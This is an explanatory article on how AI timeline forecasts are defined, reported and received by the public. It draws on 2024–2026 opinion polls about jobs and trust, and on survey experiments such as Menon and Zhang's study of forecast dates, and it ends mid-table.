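# Public communication of AI timelines and its effect on public understanding and trust

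## What an AI timeline states and what listeners can take from it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a specified ability or cause a specified change in the world. For years such forecasts circulated mainly among researchers. Today the leaders of AI companies give them in interviews, independent forecasters publish them with charts and probabilities, and newspapers turn both into headlines, often with dates only a few years away. People disagree about whether this benefits the public. A date can prompt people to prepare for something they would otherwise have ignored, but it can also damage the forecaster's reputation if it passes without the predicted event. The effect depends largely on what the forecaster stated, which is usually more than a single year, and on how much of it reached the listener.

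### What the date is a date for

Every timeline needs a milestone, the defined event that the forecaster is trying to date. Two forecasters who use different milestones can name years a decade apart without disagreeing about anything, so their dates cannot be compared directly.

The milestone most often in the news is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Speakers differ on the exact definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes training a system only on knowledge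 available up to 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, October 2026). An AI that could do most of the world's office work might still fail this test.

Some specialists think AGI has already arrived. Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people can give an open-ended range of tasks to a system that has mastered language. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that today's systems do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text.

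OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 showed how a loose definition of AGI affects public communication. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Constantin (2026) leaves out this reservation in the headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the remark as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. Whatever Brockman meant, nobody can check a forecast of a spiritual concept, because no observation would show that it was wrong.

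Other forecasters ask about AI's consequences instead of comparing it with human minds. Some forecast transformative AI, which is AI that changes work and society on a very large scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gives an example of such a timeline in its post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In 2021, Eli Lifland, now a member of the group, roughly shared the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky's view that the chance of transformative AI was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. This is a timeline in its proper form, with probabilities attached to dates and about a third left for after 2100 or never.

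Sarma and colleagues add that technical capability, deployment in the economy and the transformation of society may come at different times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six end points that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the first system with some particular ability, the takeover of AI research by AI, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone.

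Even specialists lose track of which milestone a forecast refers to. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although the two events are nearly identical. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that the occupation milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues had told respondents in both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption".

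### Who publishes timelines and how they travel

Company leaders tend to give a year or a range and no probability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Die Welt* that he expected "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Earlier in 2026 Hassabis said that AGI was three to five years away, and in October he said two to three. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had also said two to three years, but for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". A listener can't tell whether "two to three years" means slightly better than even odds or near certainty. These speakers know what their laboratories are building, and they also have products to sell and investors to keep. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures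 they predict.

Independent forecasters usually define the milestone, spread probability over many years and state their conditions. Some pool many people's guesses on forecasting platforms, and others extrapolate from the growth of computing power. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, found that both methods put the central estimate for AGI in the 2030s. Readers can easily miss these details, though. The full title of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, while the text gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, and assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

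Surveys of researchers are the third source. They draw on many people who know the technology, but as Grace and colleagues concede, expertise in AI research does not imply skill at forecasting. The researchers' answers are also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

Few people read AI timelines first-hand. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In November the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of talks and a long podcast interview, and Mowshowitz summarised the talks for newsletter readers. The *Free Press Journal* in India repeated Hassabis's forecast from a *Wall Street Journal* profile. Each retelling can omit the milestone, the condition or the probability. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying* that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new 50% date and reported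 the difference as a delay.

### One forecast and its headlines

An invented example shows how easily that happens. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster publishes the probabilities in the second column below for a well-defined milestone. The last two columns apply a year later, if the milestone has not been reached.

| Arrival | Chance, start of 2027 | Running total | Chance, start of 2028 | Running total |
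|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% | – | – |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 2029 | 12% | 44% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| 2030 | 9% | 53% | 11.0% | 42.7% |
| 2031 | 7% | 60% | 8.5% | 51.2% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% | 76% | 19.5% | 70.7% |
| 2036–2045 | 14% | 90% | 17.1% | 87.8% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% | 12.2% | 100% |

The modal year is the single most likely year, here 2027 with 18%. (The 16% further down covers four years, so each gets about 4%.) The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. The probabilities add up to 44% by the end of 2029 and 53% by the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030, around the end of August if the 9% is spread evenly over the year. The forecast has no average date because part of the last 10% is "never".

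Three editors now write headlines about the forecast. One writes that the forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year, another that the odds are even by 2030, and the third that there is an 82% chance the event will not happen in 2027. All three headlines are accurate, but a reader who saw them in the same week could reasonably conclude that the forecaster was confused or that the headlines came from rival camps. The forecast is skewed because the event cannot happen before today but may take decades, so the most likely year (the mode) is earlier than the year by which the odds are even (the median).

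Then 2027 passes and nothing happens. The forecaster removes the 18% and divides every other figure by 0.82 so that they again total 100%. The later years keep the same likelihoods relative to one another, so 2028 is still seven-sixths as likely as 2029. But the running total now reaches 50% around the start of November 2031, which makes the median about 14 months later than before. The headline "Forecaster delays AI by a year" would be true, but most readers would think the forecaster had backed down.

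The effect is odder still for someone who follows the forecast from year to year. The median was about three years and eight months away at the start of 2027, and about three years and ten months away at the start of 2028. The increase comes from dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.82 once the earlier dates have passed, though it looks like evasion.

Forecasters also learn things during the year, so an actual revision mixes this arithmetic with new evidence. Readers can separate the two only if they have the full set of probabilities and not just a headline year. They can then rescale the old forecast and see how far the new one departs from it.

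The quiet year also doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong, because the forecast gave that outcome an 82% chance. A fair test needs many forecasts, to check whether about 18 in 100 of the events given an 18% chance happen. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few settled forecasts for such checks. Giving a number still carries some risk for the forecaster. One who had given 2027 a 95% chance would have a lot to explain, while a company head who had said "probably quite soon" would not.

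A listener can take the 18% chance seriously when making plans without believing that the event will happen in 2027. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when 2027 passes without the event.

### What a message can change, and how to find out

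A published timeline can affect four things: awareness, accurate understanding, trust and support for action. Awareness is knowing that such forecasts exist and concern the near future. Accurate understanding is being able to restate the forecast roughly as the forecaster meant it, including the 82%. Trust is the belief that the speaker is both competent and honest. These two judgments can change separately, since a reader may think a forecaster who revises a date is more honest but less competent. Support for action means backing a step such as a law, a retraining scheme or a pause in development.

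A forecast can have one of these effects without the others. The "2027" headline is probably the best of the three for awareness and the worst for understanding. It might also raise support for action because readers mistake an 18% chance for a promise, and that support would be at risk if the predicted event had not happened by January 2028. Someone else may understand the forecast, trust its author and still oppose regulation. Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast can weigh the same risks and benefits differently.

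Pollsters can measure all four by asking a sample of the population the same questions to learn how many people have heard of a forecast, can restate it, trust its author or want a law. They can measure changes by repeating the poll later, but the causes are harder to establish. Suppose people who have heard of the invented forecast trust AI companies less than people who have not. The forecast may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted the companies may follow AI news more closely. A fall in trust between two polls is just as hard to explain, because other things happened in between.

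A survey experiment deals with this by randomly giving people different texts and then asking everyone the same questions. One group might read the "2027" headline, another the "82%" headline and a third an article about something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, including in their distrust of companies. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference. Psychologists have used this method to test whether speakers lose trust when they admit uncertainty.

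Grace and colleagues tested the effect of question wording in their survey of researchers. They asked half the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second's. A survey with only one wording would have produced a date around 2040 or around 2057, without showing how much the wording had affected it.

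The method cannot isolate the cause of a difference when the versions being compared differ in several ways. The questions that produced the 2047 and 2116 forecasts did. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations followed a series of questions on particular jobs. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap. An experiment that compares an alarming article containing a date with a calm article containing none has the same problem, because the date may have had little to do with any difference in readers' responses.

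Sample size also limits what a survey experiment can detect. With 1,000 people in each group and answers near 50%, chance alone can easily separate two groups by up to about 4 percentage points. A null result, or no detectable effect, therefore doesn't rule out a small one. Participants also typically read one text once and answer a few minutes later. Outside the survey, people encounter timelines over months, from speakers who contradict one another and in headlines they half read. The only evidence on the effect of that exposure comes from polls and particular episodes.

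## What the public knew and expected before September 2026

Pollsters have questioned the public about AI many times since 2023, but they have seldom asked about dates. Most ask whether people feel hopeful or worried, or whether they think AI will reduce the number of jobs. The fullest evidence on dates comes from a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). The three sociologists invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 (25.4%) completed a questionnaire online or on paper between 24 June and 21 October 2024.

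### Expected dates in Sweden

Respondents said whether AI "will" or "will not" lead to each of six developments. Those who answered "will" then picked a period, from less than a year to more than 20 years. The table groups these periods and rounds the percentages.

| Development | Within 10 years | In 11–20 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
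| Very large increase in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 20% | 16% | 4% | 60% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 28% | 10% | 1% | 61% |
| Superintelligent machines that humans cannot control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |
| Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |

The bottom row, AI that matches people at every job, is the closest to AGI. Swedes disagreed mainly about whether this would ever happen, and much less about when. Seven in ten respondents thought it never would, about 23% expected it within 20 years, and only 5% expected it later. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which puts AGI "beyond 20 years".

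More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI that could do every job (28%), which is odd because an AI able to outwit humanity should also be able to do people's jobs. Respondents may have thought of nurses and plumbers when they read "all types of jobs". Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their question resembles the one about occupations that produced the estimate of 2116 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and it may have made their respondents more sceptical too.

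The yes-or-no format also hid uncertainty. A respondent who thought mass unemployment had a 40% chance of happening had to answer yes or no, and probably answered no. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, an older US survey from a research centre on AI governance, avoided this problem by asking people for the probability that such AI would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years.

Self-rated knowledge had little to do with the dates Swedes gave. Respondents rated their knowledge on a four-point scale from "no knowledge at all" to "very good knowledge". Among people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their knowledge higher gave slightly later dates (a correlation of 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Fors Connolly and colleagues found no significant relationship for the other five developments.

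Self-rated knowledge was more closely related to whether people expected AI to have much effect. The researchers sorted respondents statistically into optimists (47%), people who expected both benefits and serious harms (42%), and sceptics who expected little of either (11%). People who rated their knowledge as good had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but knowledge did not clearly distinguish optimists from people who also expected harm.

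Three-quarters of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than the rest. Their answers also predate *AI 2027* and most of the forecasts that have since made headlines.

### American dates beside specialists' dates

American surveys that ask for dates mostly use a looser milestone than AGI. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll of US adults conducted on 14–18 May 2026. In the poll, 18% said that AI already heavily influenced their daily lives, 45% expected it to do so within five years, and 16% thought it never would. Some respondents could count a chatbot that writes their emails as a heavy influence, so these answers are not forecasts of AGI.

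An older survey by the research firm Public First did ask about human-level AGI, and its respondents on average expected it between 2023 and 2029. This result may conflict less than it seems to with Sweden's 72% for "never", because an average date can include only the people who gave one, and many respondents may not have.

The best comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks specialists and the public the same questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts were AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and members of the public, most of whom had taken part in earlier research.

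Members of the public, experts and superforecasters estimated when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among the experts and 2028 among the superforecasters. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a similar gap in the panel's earlier surveys. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

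The public's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage 3-hour tasks at the same success rate. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

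The experts' date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives this century. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year it would exist if they did agree. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050. Together, these answers imply a chance of only about 40% by 2050, half of the 80%. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with the year 2047.

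Older surveys of AI researchers show that such dates can move by more than a decade in a year. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). In a 2022 survey the date was 2060, according to Sarma and colleagues, and a year later it was 2047. The panel that gave 2050 was made up of different people and was asked about a different milestone, so its later date does not mean that specialists have become more cautious. The specialists surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* also gave even odds by 2050, but they were forecasting computers with experiences of their own. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

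The public expected slower AI progress than specialists did, but this evidently did not reassure them. 42% of the public told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

The public also changed its view of AI's future importance less than experts and superforecasters did, despite nine months of forecasts and new models. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate 7 and the rise of humans rates 10. The average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but by only 0.07 among the public, to 7.25.

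### Jobs, harm and pace in American polls

American pollsters have asked about jobs more than about any technical milestone. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) surveyed 3,488 members of a standing panel. YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026) and also asked about jobs in a poll with *The Economist* (YouGov, 2026). In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a joint project with Bentley University, only 6% of respondents expected more jobs, according to Semafor.

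| Poll | Date in 2026 | Period in the question | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Little or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 13–16 February | None | 63% | 7% | 12% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | None | 70% | 7% | 18% |
| CBS News | 13–15 May | None | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | Next 20 years | 71% | 5% | 10% |
| Gallup | Released in July | Next 10 years | 79% | 6% | – |

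The 18% who told CBS News that AI would create jobs probably reflect the choice of answers rather than a rise in optimism between March and May. The three answers in the CBS poll add up to 100%, while those in YouGov's February poll add up to 82%, so nearly a fifth of YouGov's respondents chose none of them. In the CBS poll, people with no opinion had to choose one of the three answers, and some apparently chose "increase".

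Comparing each pollster's results with its own earlier ones is safer. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026, and from 64% to 71% in Pew's between 2024 and 2026. Gallup's figure fell from 75% to 73% in 2025, then rose to 79%. YouGov found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026. Pessimism about jobs has probably grown, but estimates of the increase vary by pollster.

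Whether Americans have become more negative about AI in general depends on the starting year. In Gallup's surveys, 39% now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but almost the same as the 40% in 2023. In Pew's surveys, the share who say the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 52% again in 2026. Among adults under 30, however, that share rose from 42% to 55% between 2023 and 2026, while among older groups it changed little or fell.

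Quinnipiac's and Gallup's results are not directly comparable because only Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% of them did. Quinnipiac's respondents sound more hostile, since 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Questions about pace come closer to timelines. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% more slowly. About half the country had therefore expected slower development, though the poll question did not measure how fast they had expected it to be. The public also had a low opinion of the technology itself. In 2026, Gallup's respondents still rated AI below people at every task the pollster had also asked about in 2023, including driving and giving medical advice.

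Far more people object to the pace of AI than are surprised by it. YouGov found on 9–11 May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slowly. Three weeks later YouGov reported 65%, 22% and 1%. The six-point drop does not show a fall in alarm, because the later figures leave 12% with no opinion and the earlier ones leave nobody. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said "too quickly" rose slightly, to about 74%.

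These Americans, the audience for company leaders' forecasts, are suspicious of the companies. When CBS News asked separately about four possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI, 78% of respondents believed the companies wanted to replace human workers, and 78% believed they wanted more power for themselves. But 71% believed they wanted scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% believed the companies wanted both to replace workers and to advance science. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and CBS News reported that these doubters were especially likely to expect job losses. In Gallup's survey, only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

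A chief executive who forecasts large job losses is therefore speaking to people who mostly think the industry wants those losses. The audience might take the forecast as an insider's admission or as advertising, and the polls cannot show which.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

Most Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs do not expect it to take theirs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

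*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, shows a smaller gap between expecting AI to harm employment and worrying about one's own work. The centre surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, including 1,241 people who took part both times. In the summer, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years. In the spring, 29% were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Because 30% of the spring sample did not work, that is about 41% of those who did. The question also covered losing some hours, which is a milder prospect than becoming obsolete.

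Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, commented that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. This may be wishful thinking, but both beliefs could also be correct. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers would also be right to expect to keep theirs.

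Some evidence suggests that many people expect only modest job losses. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for numerical estimates rather than just the direction of change. The median respondent in every group expected only a small fall in the share of adults who work or are looking for work, about what an ageing population would cause anyway. This measure still counts people who lose a job and look for another, so it could miss much of the disruption. Even so, the public's forecast is hard to reconcile with an expectation that most work will disappear.

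Quinnipiac's two questions about jobs also didn't specify a time period, which matters because a 60-year-old worker can expect AI to take over their occupation within 20 years and still feel safe until retirement. A shortage of openings hurts people who don't have a job yet, but pollsters asked only employed people about their own jobs. Among Quinnipiac's youngest respondents, born between 1997 and 2008, 81% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 26% of those with jobs feared for their own.

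The gap narrows when a question covers more people. In YouGov's poll of 9–11 May, 51% of respondents were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depended on, as were 60% of adults under 30.

### Worry without priority

Salience, or how highly people rank an issue against others, is a stricter measure than worry, because a poll respondent can be worried about any number of things. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. A month later, Fox News asked voters to name the most important issue facing the country in their own words. According to the May 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, AI did not appear as a category, and all the answers Fox News filed under "other" totaled 1%. According to the same essay, AI was outside the top 20 issues in a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose, although in January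 it had been rising in importance faster than any other issue.

In Annenberg's summer survey, 76% of respondents had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, so lack of awareness does not explain this low ranking. A question about AI brings the subject to mind, but in an open question it competes with prices, health care and that week's news. Respondents can also give only one main answer, and someone who fears losing a job to AI may well say "the economy". The 1% figure therefore shows how few people treated AI as a separate political issue, and understates how many cared about its effects.

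Wording also affects how much worry people report. Someone who rarely thinks about AI can still tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" about it. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 US adults on how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and society. A majority chose "only a little bit" (37%) or "not at all" (19%).

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that real political backlash will come only if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI, though it calls that threshold speculative. Annenberg's data fit the idea that people react more to concrete local changes than to distant ones. Between its two surveys, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to harm the country over ten years stayed about the same (42%,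 then 39%).

### Whether people who know more like AI less

The share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, according to Gallup. Over the past year, the share who think AI does more harm than good also rose. These trends alone don't show that people like AI less as they learn more about it, though Triantoro came close to saying so when she noted that the youngest adults in Quinnipiac's poll were the most familiar with AI tools and the most pessimistic about jobs: "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions."

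A CBS News poll in May found the opposite. Adults under 30 were less likely than older adults to expect fewer jobs (57%, against 70% of people aged 45 to 64). CBS suggested that this might be because younger adults know AI better, but familiarity can hardly explain both findings.

National increases in both familiarity with AI and dislike of it are weak evidence that one causes the other. The people who feel more knowledgeable may not be the ones who have turned against AI. News of layoffs, or a new system at work, could increase both familiarity and dislike, and worry can lead people to read about AI. A better check is to compare individuals within one poll, as Quinnipiac's figures allow.

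| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat excited | Expect more harm than good in daily life | Say AI's leaders do not represent their interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 44% | 54% | 64% |
| A good amount | 39% | 44% | 53% | 55% |
| Just some | 35% | 37% | 55% | 43% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 12% | 61% | 29% |

People who said they knew a great deal were the most likely to be very concerned, but they were also far more excited than people who knew hardly anything, and no more likely to expect harm. Feeling informed went with stronger feelings of both kinds. The last column looks like the clearest case of knowledge breeding distrust, yet most of its rise comes from people who would otherwise have said that they didn't know enough to answer. That reply fell from 69% in the bottom row to 27% in the top one, and the share who felt represented rose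 as well, from 1% to 9%. (The top row contains only about 200 people, so differences of a few points mean little.)

By contrast, people who used AI heavily were less likely to expect harm from it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Almost the same share of both groups expected a negative effect on jobs, at 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users.

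None of these questions measured whether people understood AI timelines. Self-rated knowledge measures how informed people feel, and they can feel very well informed after a month of alarming headlines without understanding the forecasts. The pollsters did not ask respondents to restate a forecast or explain what a 50% chance by 2030 means.

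## Experiments that told people when AI might take jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but polls cannot show whether a forecast with a date in it makes people worry more or want the government to act. In March 2024, Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested this with a sample of 2,440 US adults by changing the date in a message and keeping the rest the same. They published the results in *The Journal of Politics* as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

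### One forecast with three dates

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read a short text about transformative AI, in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted date was 2026 (then about two years away), 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received no timeline.

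All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's jobs, said how confident they were in those estimates, and rated how worried they were about losing their job. They also gave their views on several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), limits on automation, funding for job retraining, and more funding for AI research.

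The control group was told neither a date nor that experts expect AI to replace nurses, so only comparisons between groups given different dates isolate the effect of the date.

Menon and Zhang found that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups of readers were more concerned than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but their policy preferences were no different. Readers also expected automation sooner, according to UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), but the shift was modest even though some of them had just read that the technology was two years away.

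UC Merced wrote near the top of its release that shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. But further down it wrote that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about distant ones, which agrees with the paper's abstract. It added that only the 2060 text, taken by itself, significantly raised worry about job loss.

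The texts gave a year with no probability attached, as headlines do. The experiment therefore tested responses to the kind of timeline that company leaders offer in interviews, not to forecasts with probabilities, such as an 18% chance in one year and a 50% chance a few years later.

### Why a nearer date should have mattered

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. A teacher who reads that AI will replace teachers in 2060 might think vaguely about the future of work. If the date were 2026, the same teacher might think about next year's mortgage payments, feel more at risk and want the government to do something.

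The results did not support this. The finding about 2060 is especially odd because the question about worry covered only the next ten years, which for people answering in March 2024 ended in 2034. A forecast that AI will start replacing workers in 2060 should, if anything, make them less worried about that period.

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a forecast of 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This fits construal level theory, because psychologists who use the theory count improbability, like time, as a kind of distance. An event that is due in two years but sounds far-fetched can feel more remote than a plausible one due in several decades. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test whether the credibility of the forecasts affected people's responses.

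Credibility could explain why readers took the 2060 forecast seriously, but not why they worried about the decade ending in 2034. Perhaps they read 2060 as the end of a gradual process that would eliminate jobs along the way. Their prior beliefs may also matter. In the Swedish survey of 2024, seven in ten people thought that AI able to do every job would never arrive. A forecast of 2060 would alarm someone who holds that view but reassure someone who already expected such AI by 2035.

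The result could also be due to chance. The release lists at least eight outcomes, and comparing three texts with a control group on eight outcomes makes 24 comparisons. Even if none of the texts had any effect, about one of the 24 comparisons would look significant on average at the usual 5% threshold. A single positive result for worry, in a direction the theory did not predict, should be replicated before anyone advises forecasters to choose later dates.

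### Effects that 610 people per group could miss

A null result means little without some idea of how large an effect the experiment could have found. An even split of 2,440 people gives 610 per group. Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. The smallest effect that a comparison of two such groups would detect 80% of the time is about

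(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/610) ≈ 0.16 standard deviations.

The square root gives the typical difference that chance alone produces between two groups of this size. A result has to exceed 1.96 times that difference to pass the 5% threshold, and adding 0.84 to the multiplier gives the size of true effect that would pass in four experiments out of five. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 0.16 standard deviations is 8 percentage points, which most campaigners would consider a large shift from one short text.

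The table shows how often an experiment of this size would detect true effects of various sizes. The last column compares the three combined groups of readers with the control group.

| True effect (standard deviations) | On an evenly split yes-or-no question | Chance of detection, one text | Chance of detection, three texts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3 points | 18% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 5 points | 42% | 57% |
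| 0.16 | 8 points | 80% | 93% |
| 0.20 | 10 points | 94% | 99% |

Pooling all readers makes small effects easier to detect, which helps explain why concern rose detectably across the whole group when most of the individual texts produced no clear result. Adjusting statistically for traits such as age and education could improve the chance of detecting small effects somewhat. The study was good at ruling out a large effect, such as a ten-point jump in support for a basic income among people who read "2026". It could easily have missed a three-point shift, which can still matter in a close vote.

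The same arithmetic shows why it is risky to rank the dates. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reported that the 2060 forecast generated more worry than the 2026 one. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.09. Only the 2060 text would differ significantly from the control group, since the threshold is about 0.11. But the two texts would differ from each other by only 0.04, which could easily happen by chance, so the significance of one effect and not the other would be weak evidence that the effects differed.

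### A politician's speech about AI and jobs

A larger experiment found that a single text can change what people want from government, at least for a few minutes. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some read no text, and the others read one of three versions of a three-paragraph statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to both promote the technology and protect workers.

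Participants could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about what they had read. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and explained why in their own words. The researchers also asked whether participants would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the three statements. The table shows the differences from the control group in percentage points.

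| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
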